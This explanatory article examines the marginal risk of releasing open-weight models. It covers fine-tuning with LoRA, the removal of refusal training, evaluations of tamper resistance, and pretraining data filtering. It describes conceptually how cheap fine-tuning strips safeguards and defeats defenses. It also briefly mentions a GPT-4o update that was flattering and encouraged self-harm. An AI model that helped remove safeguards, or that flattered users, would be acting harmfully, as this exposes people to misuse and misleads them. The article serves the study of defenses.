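# Marginal risk of open-weight model releases and the misuse of fine-tuned models

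## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and misuse

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Most people do this for harmless reasons, such as to get a better translator or a model that answers questions about their company's products. But someone can also fine-tune a model on stolen emails or photographs of a real person, and the developer cannot see this happen or take the copies back.

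How much this matters is disputed. Fraud, hacking and sexual harassment all predate AI, and criminals also abuse models that never leave a company's servers. Researchers therefore ask about marginal risk, the expected harm that a release adds compared with a stated baseline in which the model is not released. Any estimate has to start with what a developer gives up by publishing weights.

### Weights and degrees of openness

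A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input text. The program is mostly standard, but the weights are expensive to produce. They start out random, and training adjusts them over trillions of words until the model predicts text well. Image generators also run on learned weights, and their training data includes pictures.

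Many well-known downloadable models do not meet the Open Source AI Definition, although people often call any downloadable model "open source". The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also release the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers of the models that do not qualify publish the weights but not the training data or code, and some attach licenses that forbid certain uses.

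The higher bar for openness matters less for misuse than for science. Someone who wants to retrain a model needs the weights but not the original data, and a license clause will not stop someone already planning a fraud. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, whatever else the developer withholds or prohibits. Every other model is closed, and users reach it only through a service the developer controls, such as a website or a programming interface (API). Kapoor and colleagues concede that this division is reductive, but it is based on the step a developer cannot reverse, which is releasing the weights.

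### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning starts from a model's finished weights. The person doing it collects examples, often pairs of a prompt and the desired reply. A training program calculates how probable the model makes each desired reply, adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this across the whole set. The model keeps most of its general ability, and its replies become more like the examples.

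The simplest form of fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and storage. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) reported that fully fine-tuning GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory, and each customized version was a 350-gigabyte file. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), cut the memory to 350 gigabytes and the file to about 35 megabytes.

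The weights in one layer of a model form a grid, or matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA achieves the saving by leaving W frozen and learning a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The person doing the training chooses r, the rank, which is usually small. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the layer can use W + BA wherever it used W. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as it did when its developer released it.

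Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a realistic size, would adjust 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 16 instead trains two smaller matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. Together they have 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the full matrix.

The drawback is that a rank-16 correction cannot express every possible change to W. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task seldom needs a complicated change, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* later reported experiments on language models in which LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. One person's mailbox is small by that standard, so somebody with a modest amount of private text probably loses little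 by using LoRA.

LoRA also lets people share a small add-on file instead of a complete fine-tuned model. The file does nothing by itself, but it works for anyone who already has the base model. A hundred customized versions of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes as complete models, but only 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred add-ons.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers build some safeguards into the model's weights. In refusal training, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. Other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's servers. Classifiers, separate programs that sort text or images into allowed and forbidden, scan users' inputs and the model's outputs. Monitoring systems look for patterns of abuse across many conversations. Some developers check who their customers are, and they can ban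 accounts.

A developer who publishes a model's weights loses control of everything in that outer layer. When the model runs on a user's own machine, the developer has no account to ban and no log to read. The developer can publish a filter along with the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this can be very valuable. A company building an honest product may well want the filter, but a user who doesn't want it can leave it out.

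Refusal training is stored in a model's weights, so someone who downloads a typical model and types in a harmful request will often get a refusal. But refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can undo it. Casper and colleagues hold that this is true of any model, given enough of the right data, so developers can at most make the process laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that both open-weight and closed models can carry safeguards, but that those of open-weight models are much easier to remove. It adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to try, and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers.

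Closed models can also be misused. Users can trick them into harmful answers with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have weakened their refusals through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. Unlike with open-weight models, though, the developer still runs the service and can inspect the training data or shut the customer out.

### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones, and they derive the benefits and the risks from the same five. (Their six-step framework for assessing marginal risk is a separate part of the same paper.)

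Releasing a model's weights broadens access to it, and rules about who may use the model are hard to enforce once the files are out. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were soon circulating on peer-to-peer networks. Wide access lets universities and small companies work with models they could never afford to train, and it puts some competitive pressure on the few firms that can. It also gives criminals the same opportunity to use these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, where monitoring would make the search harder. Users still need some expertise and enough computing power.

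Greater customizability is the property closest to fine-tuning. It allows people to improve a model in a language that its developer neglected, or to decide for themselves what the model should discuss instead of leaving that decision to a closed developer. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that customizability protects against monoculture. If thousands of products use one identical model, a single flaw can affect them all, much as the Meltdown and Spectre attacks affected computers that shared the same few processor designs. Customizability also creates a risk, because a user who can change what a model will discuss can remove its refusals.

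Local use lets people run and adapt a model on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. Of the five properties, this one bears most directly on private data. A hospital, for example, can fine-tune a model on patient records that it could not lawfully give to an outside company. The same confidentiality also protects a thief who steals those records and trains a model on them.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show why this matters. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The same permanence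 helps researchers check earlier results, because the model stays available. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and researchers can then no longer repeat experiments that relied on them.

Open models are also hard to monitor. By default, their developers can't see what people do with them. Some legitimate research depends on this. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behavior online, including toxic speech that most closed services would have suppressed. But weak monitoring also means that misuse can go unnoticed, and it makes misuse harder to measure. Developers of closed models can count the abuse they catch, whereas Casper and colleagues note that it is hard to find out where open models have spread and what people do with them. A shortage of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that cases are rare. However, many people run open models on commercial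 hosting platforms, which know which models they serve. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these platforms.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes four kinds of benefit from openness: outside scrutiny of powerful models, research, especially on safety, wider adoption and innovation, and a spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that open models reduce single points of failure. There is some evidence for the research benefit. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety studies on a near-frontier model.

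These benefits have limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers need the training data to trace where a model's biases come from, and the weights alone do not provide it. Developers of open models generally lack the user feedback that closed developers use to improve their products. More competition among models does little to reduce market concentration further up the supply chain, in chips and computing.

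### Open-weight models in December 2026

Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best open model at hacking, where open models lag further behind closed ones than they do in general ability.

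Three months is a reasonable estimate of the best open model's lag on that index, but the lag varies by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the research group's findings, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One plausible reason is that developers can train towards questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is larger.

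The strongest open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is also too large to run at home. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site ITHome. The weights fill about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far too much for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. Users have to rent or own a cluster of servers, or go through a host. Smaller models fit on a home computer, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of these trailed the frontier by a year or less. For somebody who insists on working in complete privacy, a year is probably a better estimate of the lag than three months.

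## What fine-tuning can change in a released model

Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing requests, make it better at a task, or teach it facts about particular people and organizations. These changes require very different amounts of data, money and expertise, though discussions of misuse often treat them as one. The evidence that people can remove refusals is also much stronger than the evidence that they can teach a model facts such as who works for whom.

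### Removing refusals

Removing refusals is the easiest of these changes. Refusal training mostly affects whether a model will answer and leaves its knowledge in place, so undoing it does not require teaching the model anything. It takes little data and computing time, and any hobbyist who fine-tunes models has the skills to do it. Many users don't need even those skills, because they can download a copy that somebody else has modified. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

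In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open models of up to 8 billion weights, five of which had extra defenses. For each combination of model and modification, they searched for the settings that made the model most compliant with harmful requests, discarding any result that lowered its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. No model withstood the tampering, and a smaller trial found models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights about as easy to change. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals somewhat, so a company that adapts a model for its own product can weaken them by accident.

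Without the rule about general ability, some modified models scored as highly harmful although they had become much less capable. One dropped from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. Removing refusals gives the user only what the model had already learned, which is a lot for an ordinary writing task but may be very little in a specialized field.

### Adding a skill

How hard it is to teach a model a new skill through fine-tuning depends mainly on how much of that skill it already has. A model that writes fluent English needs only a modest set of samples to adopt a company's house style, and with LoRA, one person can train it on a rented graphics card. The person has to collect decent examples and notice when the training has gone wrong, but standard software handles most of the other work.

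Fine-tuning can cheaply add even a skill that a model has never learned. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained several models without any viral proteins and then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. These models learn from protein sequences in roughly the way a language model learns from text. The largest, with 3 billion weights, matched an unfiltered model on the main test after fine-tuning that cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time. That price excludes the team's expertise and the work of sorting the sequences.

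Harder skills can be far more expensive to add. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3. One version of the new model solved about nine-tenths of the tasks on a hacking test, while K3 had solved a third. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) attributes the difference between the two models mainly to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot used substantially more computing power for this than before, across hundreds of areas of work. Few organizations, and no fraudster working alone, could do that much training on a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

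People use fine-tuning to add harmful skills. Casper and colleagues cite reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Their existence does not show that these text models work better than an ordinary model without refusals, and estimating added harm requires that comparison.

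### Adding knowledge of people and organizations

Someone who wants to fine-tune a model on information about a particular company or person first has to get that information, which is usually the hard part for an outsider. The training run costs little because a dataset such as a stolen mailbox is small, but the model may not reliably learn the facts in it.

According to Casper and colleagues, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on trillions of words. Facts that a model knows well tend to occur in many documents, whereas an email may mention a colleague's vacation dates only once. The closest experiment on adding knowledge through fine-tuning is in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without material on biological threats, then fine-tuned them on about 24,000 documents on the subject. The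 models recovered the missing knowledge only slowly, over a run of 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, 10,000 emails of 150 words each contain about two million tokens.

This comparison is loose, because learning a scientific field is harder than learning who reports to whom, and a model that goes over a short text many times can memorize parts of it. It may still merge two people into one or invent a plausible date. A model fine-tuned on a mailbox probably learns the owner's manner, such as how they greet people and how long their sentences run, more readily than the facts. A fraudster who fine-tunes on stolen mail may therefore imitate somebody's voice well and still need another way to get the facts right.

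### Prompting and retrieval

Users can usually get accurate facts from a model more cheaply without changing its weights. In prompting, the user describes the task in the request, perhaps with a few samples to imitate. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. Neither requires training. Models can also take in far more text at once than they used to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives that model's limit as a million tokens, enough for about half of those 10,000 emails.

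O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models could answer questions about a subject they had never learned when the relevant text was in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The tested models answered well when given the abstract. The test was easy because each answer was in one short passage, while a real task may involve combining facts from dozens of files.

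The same researchers concede that if a user can find a dangerous passage by searching, the user can also read it, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues give a further reason to think that retrieval only partly replaces knowledge. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models, although Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large ones. Both points matter less for private data, because a model can read 10,000 emails in minutes while a person would need days, and understanding an email about a late delivery takes no special training.

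### When fine-tuning is worth the trouble

Fine-tuning is better than prompting at keeping a style consistent because it makes that style the model's default. A few samples in a prompt will produce a passable imitation of most writers, but the model may return to its usual style over a long text or series of messages.

Fine-tuning can also save money at large volumes. If every request needs 3,000 tokens of instructions and examples, the model processes 300 million tokens over 100,000 requests. A fine-tuned model that needs only 200 tokens per request processes 20 million. Many services cache repeated prompts, which reduces the saving, so this matters mainly to someone producing one kind of text on a large scale.

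Small models probably benefit most from fine-tuning. A large model can follow complicated instructions without it, but a small one may need it to do even a narrow job well. Once fine-tuned, the small model can do that job privately on a laptop.

Fine-tuning adds very little when a user needs only a few messages. A capable model with the right documents in its prompt will write in whatever tone the user asks for. If a fact changes, the user can edit a document, while a fine-tuned model would need retraining. Users also do not need to remove a model's refusals to get text that looks innocent, such as a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, because the request gives the model no reason to refuse.

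Customers can also fine-tune some closed models by uploading examples to the developer's service, which screens them imperfectly. Casper and colleagues describe reliably detecting disguised harmful examples as an open technical problem, and Hossain and colleagues cite attacks that got past the screening. Still, the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can step in afterwards, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can act only before the release.

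### Filtering the training data

A safeguard in an open-weight model has to keep working however users later change the weights. Maiwald and colleagues judge that the most durable safeguard so far is strict filtering, which removes dangerous material from the data before pretraining. A model that was never trained on this material has no hidden knowledge of it that a little fine-tuning could bring back.

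*Deep Ignorance* is the main demonstration of filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. First, a language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats, and a simple program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to raise concern and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then scored the rest and rejected any document above a set threshold. It was trained on nearly 200,000 labeled examples to distinguish worrying documents from general biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

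The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some models on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. For the strictest filtering, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list flagged. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, many of them harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. A model can beat chance on this test without knowing the facts, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered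 models scored at about chance on the harder version, and filtering did not lower their results in other subjects.

The team then tried to undo its own safeguard by fine-tuning the filtered models. Earlier defenses, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted this tampering for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the defenses tested alongside them. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore any of the missing biology knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other defenses.

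Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost under $100 for someone who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is no real obstacle, but they expect the text to be the bottleneck, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker's own collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. It is still unknown how good such a collection would have to be. In the protein study, the researchers already had the missing sequences in a standard research database, and filtering delayed them by 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip.

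In other experiments, filtering the training data also outlasted defenses added afterwards, but by varying amounts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with unlearning, which is extra training meant to erase a topic from a finished model. The topic was medicine, and the largest models had 1.8 billion weights. Relearning medicine took only 1.5 times as many tokens after whole documents were filtered out as it did after unlearning, but 13 times as many after individual tokens were filtered out.

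In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering out medical text. They added steps to ordinary training that make such text less probable, so that the model became actively worse at it. A model with 1 billion weights then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Suppression trades off against the model's grasp of the text it is supposed to keep, although this trade-off improved as models got larger. The models tested were small, and defenses in this field have often looked strongest in their inventors' own tests.

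More aggressive measures can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on documents containing false biology, hoping to suppress the real facts. This showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

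*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether missing knowledge accounts for all of the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. Rewriting some of a network's weights can leave every answer unchanged but alter the path that fine-tuning takes. A rewrite of this kind changed which of the published *Deep Ignorance* models relearned the material more slowly, although it removed no further data. The result covers only certain runs with a fixed budget, but it suggests that a count of fine-tuning steps partly measures how hard the weights are to train, and an attacker who uses a different method may find them easier to train.

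### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking data

In October 2026 Moonshot used a similar idea to limit hacking ability in what is now the strongest open-weight model. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of hacking ability.

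Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's figures from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

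One likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming. Finding a flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing one, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defense among the open questions about filtering. Moonshot also seems to have cut hacking material late in training. If Maier is right that the new model shares K3's base, it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, and Moonshot withheld only further training on it. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, were not trained on the flagged documents at any stage.

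The 81% describes the model as released. Someone could try to train the missing skill back in, since plenty of material on computer security is public, but the model's size would make that expensive. They could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test.

### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers have tried to make harmful fine-tuning fail. In one common design, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. After many repetitions, harmful fine-tuning should make only slow progress. A method called TAR works roughly this way. Another method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that processing harmful text scrambles its internal signals.

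These defenses have performed poorly in outside tests. Casper and colleagues note that papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas outside testers have found resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at best. Part of the gap probably arises because defenders train against a narrow set of attacks, while a real attacker can keep changing the method and settings until something works.

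Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defenses to three models, then searched for effective attacks on each. None of the defenses withstood a full-strength attack. They also tested a published model that its developers had hardened with TAR. It gave somewhat less harmful answers after the worst attack, but it scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test even before any attack, compared with 45% for the unprotected version. Part of the drop came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Some defenses did help against a deliberately weak attack with little harmful data, so they may still be useful against accidents and casual tinkering.

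Combining defenses protects against more attacks, but not all of them. Filtering cannot stop a model from using a dangerous document in its prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking could. When they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the document, every combination of defenses they tested failed. Stephen Casper is an author of *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the paper on open technical problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. However, the paper on open problems bases its conclusion about tamper resistance on tests by many other teams.

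Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, and some of the measures they discuss don't depend on resisting fine-tuning. A developer can first offer a model through a service, let customers fine-tune it there, and watch what they attempt before deciding whether to publish the weights. After a release, investigators can compare two sets of weights statistically to judge whether one model descends from the other. This may help them trace a harmful model to its source, but it doesn't stop anyone who already has the files from using them.

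### What filtering cannot remove

Filtering training data works much better for some harms than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing the data for an entire field of science or engineering can create a fairly durable safeguard, although one attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering out toxic language, or examples of compliance with harmful requests, does not give lasting protection. O'Brien and colleagues attacked another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found them no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

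Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can find most of its sources. A tendency such as rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text or from a short round of fine-tuning.

A model needs no specialized knowledge to write a phishing email, only correct grammar, a courteous tone and some idea of how colleagues write about invoices and deadlines, all of which it learns from millions of ordinary documents. To filter that out, a developer would have to remove business correspondence from the training data, which would also make the model bad at honest email. The attacker supplies the private details that make a message convincing to one recipient, and can add them in a prompt after the developer has finished filtering.

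## The definition of marginal risk and the six-step framework

A fraudster who uses an open-weight model to write phishing emails might otherwise have written them by hand or used a closed model. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst has to subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.

### Expected harm with and without a release

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm under the baseline. "Marginal" here means additional, as it does in economics, and the amount can be large. The expected harm from one kind of misuse is the product of three quantities:

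expected harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success

A release can raise any of the three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes volume uplift, where attackers launch more attacks, from efficacy uplift, where more of the attacks succeed, and target uplift, where attackers can go after larger and better-defended victims. Damage can be measured in units other than dollars. A study of sexual images could count victims, as long as both sides of the subtraction use the same unit.

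In an invented example, fraudsters without access to a newly released model send 1,000 phishing emails a year to a group of companies. Of these, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000, so the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000. With the release, the fraudsters send 1,200 emails and 2.2% succeed, so the expected loss is 1,200 × 0.022 × $5,000 = $132,000. The release therefore adds $32,000 to the expected loss. The extra emails alone would have added $20,000 and the higher success rate alone $10,000. The remaining $2,000 comes from the higher success rate of the 200 extra emails.

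Now suppose that email providers improve their filters, which cuts the success rate by a quarter. With the release, the rate falls from 2.2% to 1.65% and the loss to $99,000. Without the release, the same filters would have cut the original 2% to 1.5% and the loss to $75,000, so the release still adds $24,000. Anyone who only compares the two years might miss this harm, because $99,000 is slightly less than the companies lost before the release.

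| Invented example | Without the release | With the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filters | $100,000 | $132,000 | $32,000 |
| New filters | $75,000 | $99,000 | $24,000 |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one is a mistake, although those are the only two that anyone could observe. The year with new filters and no release never happens, so an analyst has to estimate what the companies would have lost in it.

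The comparison also depends on why the filters improved. If the providers built them with the released model and could not have built them otherwise, the new filters exist only in the world with the release. The correct comparison is then $99,000 with the release and $100,000 without it, so the release has slightly reduced the companies' losses. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open models may contribute to defenses, such as better detectors of disinformation.

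### Success in stages

The success rate covers a sequence of stages, and a model may affect only one of them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate this rate by multiplying the probabilities that each stage succeeds, given that all earlier stages have succeeded.

The 2% in the invented example might be the product of three rates: half of the emails get past the filter, a fifth of the people who receive them are taken in, and a fifth of those send money before anyone stops the payment (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02). If the released model writes more believable emails, the second rate might rise to 0.22, which would bring the overall rate to 2.2%. The improved filters cut the first rate from 0.5 to 0.375.

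An experiment on how believable the emails are would measure only the second of those figures. If banks stopped almost all suspicious payments, even much better-written emails would cost the companies very little. Many studies of misuse test only the model's output, because that is the easiest stage to test.

Attackers may also have more than one way into a system. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can enter a network through phishing or a software flaw. If the two routes are independent and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A defense that blocks phishing completely would still leave the attacker with a 10% chance.

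### Estimating the quantities

Real estimates are far less certain than the example suggests. For cybercrime without AI, Anterola and colleagues start from a published estimate of about $500 billion in global losses a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised those losses by 1%, the increase could be from $1 billion to $10 billion. People reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's internet crime center in 2024, so an analyst who used reported losses as the baseline would get a much smaller increase.

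*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method for handling such uncertain inputs. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each quantity in that estimate would change if attackers had a model that reached a given score on a relevant test. A computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' plausible ranges and multiplies them to produce a range for the total risk. The method shows where the experts disagree, but it cannot make their guesses more accurate. Its baseline also assumes almost no AI use, so the result includes harm that people could do with closed models.

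To isolate the effect of releasing weights, Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how people can access a model. They set it to 1 for a public API. It would be below 1 if only approved customers had access, and it can be above 1 for open weights, because people can use and modify the model without restriction.

A decision about publishing weights depends heavily on this multiplier, but Anterola and colleagues have less evidence for it than for the other parts of their model. They describe all their values for cyberattacks as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological attacks. For most kinds of misuse, the formula is currently more useful for checking which quantities an argument has left out than for calculating an answer.

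### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues turned that kind of check into a six-step framework based on threat modeling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The steps provide roughly the inputs to the formula, although the framework itself contains no formula.

The first step is to identify the threat by specifying the misuse, who would attempt it, and how. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses. The attacker's resources also matter, because a model that would greatly help a teenager may add little to what a government's hackers can already do.

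Second, the analyst describes the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse already occurs without open models. People sent fraudulent emails and altered photographs long before open models existed.

The third step covers existing defenses, again without open models. These can be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing child sexual abuse material. In the invented example, the second and third steps together would produce the baseline of $100,000, which the old filters had already kept down.

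The fourth step is to assess the evidence of marginal risk. The added risk may be small because the model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, or because the filters that stop human-written phishing also stop AI-written phishing. It may be large because the model makes something new possible, or because it produces more material than police and moderators can handle. The analyst should also compare the open model with closed ones and check how well the closed models' safeguards work.

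In the fifth step, the analyst asks how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Email providers, banks and legislators will respond to a new threat, so an estimate that assumes their defenses stay the same will be too high. The new filters in the invented example belong in this step, but analysts can easily forget that the filters would have worked without the release as well.

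The sixth step is to state uncertainties and assumptions, including how fast models will improve, how cheap they will become to run, and how quickly attackers will adopt them. Two analysts who agree about the present may reach opposite conclusions because they expect different things from next year's models. Stating these assumptions lets readers see why they disagree.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the importance of the fourth step with an October 2023 study by MIT researchers. The researchers looked at what a malicious user could learn from an open language model about obtaining pandemic-causing pathogens. They found the results alarming and concluded that the world needed to avoid the spread of model weights. But they did not compare the model's answers with what the same person could find online. The research organization RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found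 that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

Those follow-up studies are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they covered only models available by early 2024 and could have missed a real difference. But they did measure the relevant quantity, which the MIT study had not.

### The scoring of seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the framework to one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: spear phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, nonconsensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material. They judged whether each study covered each of the six steps fully, partly or not at all. The table shows the number of each judgment by step.

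| Step | Fully covered | Partly covered | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Existing risk | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Existing defenses | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence of marginal risk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ease of defense | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all described the threat clearly, but few measured the existing risk or how well existing defenses worked. Without those figures, one cannot calculate how much risk open models add. Four studies, including the phishing study and the MIT study, offered no evidence of marginal risk.

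Micah Musser's disinformation study showed that language models reduce the cost of writing propaganda, a sound result that covers only part of a disinformation campaign. Kapoor and colleagues object that propagandists also have to distribute what they write, which means maintaining fake accounts and evading the platforms' moderators, and they think this probably costs more than the writing. They also found no analysis of whether the extra propaganda would persuade anyone. If writing is a tenth of the cost of a campaign, to take an invented figure, a model that writes for free saves the propagandist only 10%.

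Santiago Lakatos's study of sexual images came closer. It showed that sites offering such images had tens of millions of visitors and that open models were driving the growth in services that make them. It did not compare open models with closed ones or with older tools such as Photoshop, so Kapoor and colleagues gave it partial credit for evidence of marginal risk.

Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by David Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff, covered every step. Their baseline came from forums where people share this material, where they found that less than 1% of it was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and described how users had disabled its watermarking. They also identified new harms, such as the time investigators lose telling generated images from those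 of real children in danger. Finally, they discussed possible defenses and the weaknesses of each.

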